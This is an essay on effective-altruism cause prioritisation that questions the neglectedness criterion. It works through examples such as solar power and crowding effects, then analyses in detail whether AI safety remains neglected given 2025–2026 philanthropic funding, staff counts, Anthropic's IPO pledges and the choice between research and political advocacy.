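Donors can still make a rough estimate without knowing the tipping point. Suppose a custom among 10,000 families is equally likely to collapse at any number of defections. At the start, each new defection has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive. If 5,000 families have already stopped and the custom survives, the next defection has a 1 in 5,000 chance. On these assumptions, a donor should prefer the campaign with more support, which is the opposite of what the neglectedness criterion implies. Côté and Steuwer think such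 assumptions are too weak to guide anyone, and conclude that donors may reasonably support either charities with measurable results or ones working on lumpy problems.

### Starting from nothing

Newly discovered causes also have set-up costs. saulius once counted it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes. *A cause can be too neglected* points out that this also means there is no existing knowledge to build on, a new organisation will consist of beginners, and potential supporters have never heard of the issue. By contrast, someone who wants to expand suicide hotlines can hire experienced staff or fund an existing charity. A donor should therefore judge a new cause by what it could achieve once it is set up, but count the set-up costs too, since the first few thousand dollars may help no animals.

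80,000 Hours makes an exception to the assumption of diminishing returns for fields with fewer than 100 people. Every cause that scores above 8 for neglectedness on staff numbers falls within this exception, so the assumption is least reliable where neglectedness scores are highest.

A business whose unit costs fall as it grows can borrow money, expand, undercut its competitors and repay the loan, so it will keep growing until its returns stop increasing. A charity in the same position often has to persuade donors to pay for the expansion, and few donors compare charities closely enough to notice that it has become better value. But returns can't increase forever. Even if the cost of saving a life stayed at $100 at any scale, $1 trillion would save 10 billion lives, more than there are people.

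Early work also produces information, which can justify it even when direct returns are poor. Donors may learn more from a first study of how to feed people after a global catastrophe than from another review of a familiar health programme. saulius considers set-up costs only a minor argument against new causes, partly because the value of this information can outweigh them.

Information is not always worth more in a neglected cause, though. If funders test many new ideas and back whichever look best after one study, some of their choices will be false positives. A study of a popular programme can also redirect far more money than a study of a neglected one. For example, funders already spend a lot on treating whole populations of children for parasitic worms, but researchers still disagree about the benefits. Even a disappointing result could do a lot of good by leading funders to move money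 to better programmes.

### Solar power and climate change

The objection to neglectedness matters more in practice if returns can also increase in big fields. Donny Feng argues on the EA Forum that they do in solar power. On an S-shaped curve, early investment achieves little, further investment brings rapid gains, and progress eventually levels off. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, most of it into solar, yet solar supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity. Feng thinks solar is at the start of the steep part of the curve, where more investment also builds grid storage, charging stations and other things that make solar more useful.

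Someone who prioritizes neglectedness would support geothermal energy instead, or leave climate change for a cause with a few percent of its funding. Feng believes they would miss some of the largest gains.

The investment figures don't establish that. Solar power could spread along an S-shaped curve over time even if each extra dollar did less good than the one before. Much of the money also comes from private investors who expect a profit, and a donor who pays for a solar farm they would have built anyway adds very little.

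Learning from experience is a better argument, but it mostly favours giving early. The price of solar panels has fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of the total ever produced. As that total grows, each extra panel lowers later prices by a smaller percentage, though the saving applies to every panel that follows. The benefit therefore depends on the ratio of future panels to those already built, which was much higher when the industry was tiny.

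Feng's argument works better for things that solar power needs but investors won't pay for, such as changes to grid rules. A donor could find an excellent opportunity there even though the total budget for climate change is large. The size of that budget is still a good reason not to pay for more panels.

### Attracting and displacing other funders

Crowding in and crowding out are changes in what other people give in response to one person's contribution, so they are separate from the returns curve, which describes what money achieves once it reaches a cause. Suppose a $1 million grant attracts another $2 million from funders who would otherwise have spent it on something half as good. The grant then does as much good as $2 million given to the cause, because it contributes $1 million directly and moving the other $2 million adds half of that money's value.

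Crowding in can favour neglected causes. Feng suggests that a grant to an obscure field may draw other donors' attention to it, while one more grant to a famous field would not. Crowding in can also favour larger fields, which offer experienced partners and more political influence. If several campaigns were equally worthwhile and every protester joined the smallest protest, none might grow large enough to succeed. Advocates for plant-based and cultivated meat, a field with growing commercial and government interest, have helped secure more than $2 billion in public funding in the past few years.

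Crowding out depends more on the kind of work than on the size of the field. Côté and Steuwer argue that when a charity builds schools, the government may spend less on education or never learn to provide it, so the country gains little at first and may lose in the long run. Campaigning alongside a government against child marriage is more likely to strengthen what it already does. Broi cites a similar worry that when charities replace public services, the poor people most likely to lobby the government may switch to the charity and take their complaints there, which makes lasting reform harder. Crowding out would reduce the value of work on even a very neglected cause if the state might otherwise do that work.

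These arguments are about incentives, and none of them includes an estimate of how much money a typical grant attracts or displaces. Without one, a donor can't assume that neglected causes do better in general. A donor can learn more by looking at the particular funders involved and whether any of them has said what would persuade them to give.

### Replacing neglectedness with leverage

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, offered "leverage" as an alternative to the term "neglectedness" in an appendix to *What We Owe the Future*. Some effective altruists would replace neglectedness with leverage entirely. By leverage they mean the difference one more person can make to a problem, whether that difference shrinks or grows as others join.

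One of their arguments is that success can raise the value of later work. Suppose humanity faces two independent threats, each with a 50 percent chance of destroying it, so the chance of surviving both is 25 percent. Removing one threat raises that chance to 50 percent, and removing the other then raises it to 100 percent. If the two are equally hard to remove, the second success does twice as much good for the same effort, because people who are safe from one threat have more to gain from escaping the other.

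Leverage is closer to what a donor wants to know, but estimating it requires judgements about thresholds, set-up costs and how other funders will react, whereas a budget is often public. Using the term also risks a new form of double counting. If leverage already means all the good that one more person would do, multiplying it by scale and tractability counts them twice. 80,000 Hours' formula can already handle increasing returns, as long as people give a very high tractability score to a cause just below a threshold.

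## Is AI safety still neglected?

AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Effective altruists took up the cause partly because hardly anyone else was paying for it. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total spending in 2017 at about $9 million. Philanthropists alone expect to give around 200 times as much in 2026, and the founders and staff of one AI company have promised far larger sums.

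### Money and staff in 2026

The entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of the main philanthropic funders, add up to roughly $570 million of grants in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and, if it stays on track, over $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about as much as Coefficient Giving gave to all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

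The $1.85 billion is probably too high as a measure of one year's spending. Some money appears twice because funders give through each other. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is an estimate, and the foundation hasn't published a list of its AI safety grants. Some commitments also cover several years, such as Coefficient Giving's $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The total also depends on what counts as AI safety. Pierre Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) counts only "strict" AI safety and starts from $220 million for 2025, well under half of Manifund's total.

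Government spending is harder to add up. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, but part of that comes from companies and charities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university researchers awards of about $1.5 million for one year's work. Neither figure includes what governments spend on their own safety institutes.

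Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety, 600 of them in technical roles. A commenter pointed out that dozens of organisations were missing, and McAleese agreed to look into them.

| What the figure counts | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All spending on AI safety | 2017 | $9 million |
| Philanthropic grants | 2025 | $570 million |
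| Philanthropic grants, expected | 2026 | $1.85 billion |
| UK Alignment Project, whole fund | November 2026 | over £27 million |
| Full-time staff | 2022 | 400 |
| Full-time staff | September 2025 | 1,100 |

The grant totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, and nobody outside the companies seems to have a reliable figure for it. Under 80,000 Hours' rule, company safety researchers count as direct effort, even if their employer also profits. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company's safety research has both public benefit and for-profit value, and that it keeps the work in-house for that reason. The rule doesn't count engineers who make a chatbot follow instructions because customers want it to, and any effect they have on the risk belongs under tractability.

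The neglectedness score leaves out company research, but adding $1 billion a year for it would lower the score by only 0.4 points. Company research matters more when a donor chooses a project, because companies will pay for research that improves their products whether or not anybody donates, but have less reason to pay for outside criticism of them.

### Promised money

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, a commitment worth $112 billion at the offer price, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is about 60 times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026, but it is a stock of wealth, not an annual budget. Canelakes (2026) calls the pledge "voluntary, revocable" in a headline, and its value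 depends on the share price.

Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the company's $1.5 trillion valuation when it listed. Employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic matches their pledges. About half of the staff take part, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic expects all these commitments to total roughly 20 percent of its shares, according to a passage quoted in *Five Percent, If* (Token Runner, 2026). That would be about $300 billion at the same valuation.

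Nobody has publicly said how much of this is for AI safety. The examples Anthropic gives for its fund are large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers who lose out to AI. Employees may prefer global health or animal welfare. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

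Chuzeville estimated the share that will reach AI safety from assumptions about when donors can sell, how fast they give and which causes they choose. In the central scenario, annual funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well, and its capacity doesn't catch up with funding until 2033. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and parts of it already look too low. Coefficient Giving alone committed $352 million in August 2026, nearly as much as the whole field receives in the model in 2027, though the model defines AI safety more narrowly.

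Pledged money can take a long time to be paid out. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). By late September, it had approved over $750 million of grants across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures that Manifund cites.

### What growth does to the score

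Each tenfold rise in spending lowers the neglectedness score by two points. The last column of the table assumes logarithmic returns and no other changes.

| Annual spending | Neglectedness score | Good done by the next dollar, compared with $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million (2017) | 8.1 | 11 times |
| $100 million (80,000 Hours' old estimate) | 6 | the same |
| $570 million (2025) | 4.5 | about a sixth |
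| $1.85 billion (expected in 2026) | 3.5 | about a nineteenth |
| $10 billion (hypothetical) | 2 | a hundredth |

80,000 Hours' old total score for AI was 26. If spending is $1.85 billion a year and scale and tractability are unchanged, the total falls to about 23.5. Factory farming, with its present $400 million, scores about 19 to 21. AI safety is still ahead, but the low end of the gap, about 2.5 points, is now a close call by 80,000 Hours' standards.

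If spending on AI safety grew from $100 million to $10 billion, its score would fall by four points, the smallest gap 80,000 Hours treats as meaningful. AI safety would then score 22, only 1 to 3 points above factory farming. The old score assumed a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, so raising that to 100 percent would restore only two of the lost points. To recover the other two, doubling the effort would have to cut the risk by 10 percent instead of 1 percent. AI safety's lead could also widen again if Anthropic's donors give generously to animal charities, since factory farming would then become less neglected too.

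AI safety looks much less crowded when measured by staff than by funding. Its roughly 1,100 workers give it a score of 5.9, against 3.5 for funding. 80,000 Hours' table assumes about $100,000 of spending per worker. If the whole workforce has grown by a fifth since 2025, roughly the annual rate McAleese found for technical staff, AI safety now has about $1.4 million in expected grants per worker. Computing costs, multi-year grants and organisations missing from the staff count explain some of this fourteenfold difference, but probably not all of it. 80,000 Hours would use the lower score, which suits a donor. Someone deciding whether to work in the field should probably give more weight to the higher one.

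### The comparison with AI capabilities

People often call AI safety neglected because the world spends much more on making AI systems more capable. OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, nearly three times McAleese's count for the whole safety field. A reader commenting on McAleese's analysis estimated that capabilities staff were growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, compared with 21 percent for technical safety staff.

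The ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending doesn't measure diminishing returns in safety work. If AI companies doubled their spending on capabilities, safety researchers would have as many untried ideas as before. Capabilities spending affects the value of an additional dollar spent on safety only if it changes the size of the problem or what safety work can achieve.

Faster AI development could raise or lower the marginal return on safety funding. It may raise the risk, which increases the scale of the problem, and it leaves less time to turn money into working organisations. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that new AI capabilities have also given safety researchers useful tools, and that AI progress has drawn more qualified people into the field and made politicians more willing to listen. A ratio of budgets does not measure these effects.

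Opponents' spending matters more directly in lobbying. Suppose the chance that a safety bill passes equals the safety side's share of all lobbying, S/(S + C), where S is the safety side's spending and C is the industry's. The effect of another dollar for safety is then

C/(S + C)²

According to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, the industry spent over $100 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest safety group of one legal type spent $310,000. With those two sums in the formula, another $1 million for safety raises the chance of passing the bill by about 1 percentage point. If the safety side already had $20 million, another $1 million would still add 0.7 points. Returns fall by less than a third while spending grows 65-fold, so a small budget is hardly an advantage by itself. If the industry doubled its spending instead, that first extra $1 million would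 have half the effect, so being more heavily outspent would make a safety donation worth less. Real votes don't follow such a simple rule, and much of the industry's lobbying isn't about safety, but the example shows why a lopsided ratio doesn't prove that a donation will do a lot of good.

### What funders say about their next grant

Coefficient Giving argued in October 2025 that work on AI risk was "profoundly underfunded". It estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9–15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. By Manifund's figures for 2026, climate philanthropy would be 5 to 8 times as large, if it hasn't changed since 2023.

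Coefficient Giving's estimate of marginal returns is more useful evidence. The organization said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, its main funder. Good Ventures was unwilling to support some of the recipients, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Other groups needed more than one funder to seem independent, and many wanted only a minority of their budget to come from Good Ventures. A dollar from another donor could therefore release about another dollar from Good Ventures, a form of crowding in.

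This estimate supports giving by new donors, but it doesn't show that AI safety beats other causes, because it compares AI safety grants only with each other. Most of the advantage comes from who the donor is. Coefficient Giving published the figure while it was trying to recruit donors, and before it roughly tripled its own commitments.

Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post gives a different reason for urgency. It says that money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones. The field can therefore still use more money, but the unfunded projects near the margin are less good than those already funded.

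### Giving before the wave

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics at the nonprofit SecureBio, made a similar argument about timing in December 2025. If Anthropic's staff are about to give a lot to the charities a donor likes, the donor should give sooner, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports. Kaufman imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9 percent but next year's by only 1 percent. If returns are logarithmic in each year, it would do nearly nine times as much good this year as next.

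The calculation assumes that nobody else moves money between years. Big funders who expect the same rise in funding can spend more now and save less for later, as Coefficient Giving is doing. If funding rose from $1.85 billion in 2026 to the $6.84 billion in Chuzeville's scenario for 2028, giving early would still have an advantage of 3.7 times, but more early giving would shrink it further.

The money may also not arrive. In 2022 effective altruists planned around grants from the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed. Some quit their jobs to start AI safety organisations, and then FTX collapsed. Kaufman thinks Anthropic is different, because nobody would claw back donations of honestly earned shares even if their price crashed. But a crash would still leave charities that had expanded early without the funding they were counting on. Early gifts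 are safer for work that is useful by itself than for preparations that are useful only if the expected donations arrive.

Some groups will gain little from the new money in any case. The publication Transformer expects Anthropic's donors to favour alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), safety evaluations and moderate policy work, and to avoid groups such as PauseAI and MIRI that want to halt or sharply restrict AI development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives to stay impartial. A donor with no ties to the industry can support groups that many of the new donors can't or won't fund.

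### Research and political advocacy

*Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that donors should give to political advocacy because technical research already has plenty of money. MATS, a training programme for researchers, got nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Such research charities in the US are usually 501(c)(3) organisations, which can lobby only a little and can't support candidates. 501(c)(4) organisations can lobby without limit, but donations to them aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations can't easily fund them.

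Giving to a lobbying group instead of to research has a moderate tax cost. For a donor with an income of $5 million, a $1 million gift to research costs about $659,000 after tax, so a gift to a lobbying group must do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to break even. The post argues that it does, because companies can ignore safety research unless the law requires them to use it.

The evidence for a shortage is mixed. The author searched 158 grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025 for the word "policy" and found only three policy grants, but a commenter named several large ones the search had missed. The $310,000 is also only what one group spent on lobbying, and Anthropic gave $20 million to another advocacy group, Public First Action. But Anthropic says it won't use its new fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so a large part of the promised money won't reach this work.

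Michael Dickens's *Where I am donating in 2025* (2025) favours groups seeking a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. In a comment on *Stop donating to AI safety research*, Dickens said that advocacy groups of both legal types are short of money because most big funders dislike their aims, but that this might change within a year. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* attributes the closure of one such group, CAIP, to funders' unusually high standards for advocacy and to CAIP's own hiring mistakes. Funders might set high standards out of bias or because clumsy lobbying can do harm, and a small budget is a good sign for donors only in the first case.

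### Is money or talent scarcer?

Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving believes the scarcest resource is people who can find and assess projects. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year.

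The blogger Scott Alexander replied by naming five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He also asked why the Survival and Flourishing Fund could move millions with part-time advisers if grantmaking was so hard. Muehlhauser said good groups still have funding gaps because some want donors other than Coefficient Giving, some would spend the extra money on things that fall below its bar for funding, and others are waiting for its staff to review them.

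Only the second of these is a case of diminishing returns. A donor who already knows a good group in the queue can get around the shortage of grantmakers by funding that group directly. Giving the money to Coefficient Giving instead adds less, because staff time already limits how much it can spend well.

Evidence from its technical safety team also suggests that the budget had been small because too few people were looking for projects, not because good projects had run out. The team roughly tripled in size, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, yet its grantmakers judged that the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. Under logarithmic returns, with nothing else changing, the marginal return would have fallen by more than two-thirds. However, the judgement is the funder's own, and AI progress may have made safety work more valuable in the meantime.

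### Choosing a project

Trevor Levin, who has worked on AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, once called neglectedness "a disaster" for effective altruism, admitting that this was hyperbole. Levin complains that people drop a promising plan as soon as they hear the field is crowded. American politics is very crowded, yet effective altruists found they could do better polling and message-testing than established groups. Levin would instead ask directly whether a project improves on what others are doing.

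Critics replied that such successes were in neglected corners of crowded fields, which is the boundary problem again. For example, one said that information security in the American government gets plenty of attention, while security standards for the data centres that train the most advanced AI models get little. Both sides would investigate the specific project and ask who else would do it. The $1.85 billion total does little to answer that question. A new alignment laboratory may be competing with Resolution, a research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, while Muehlhauser's list of projects that nobody has started includes a credible scorecard of AI companies.
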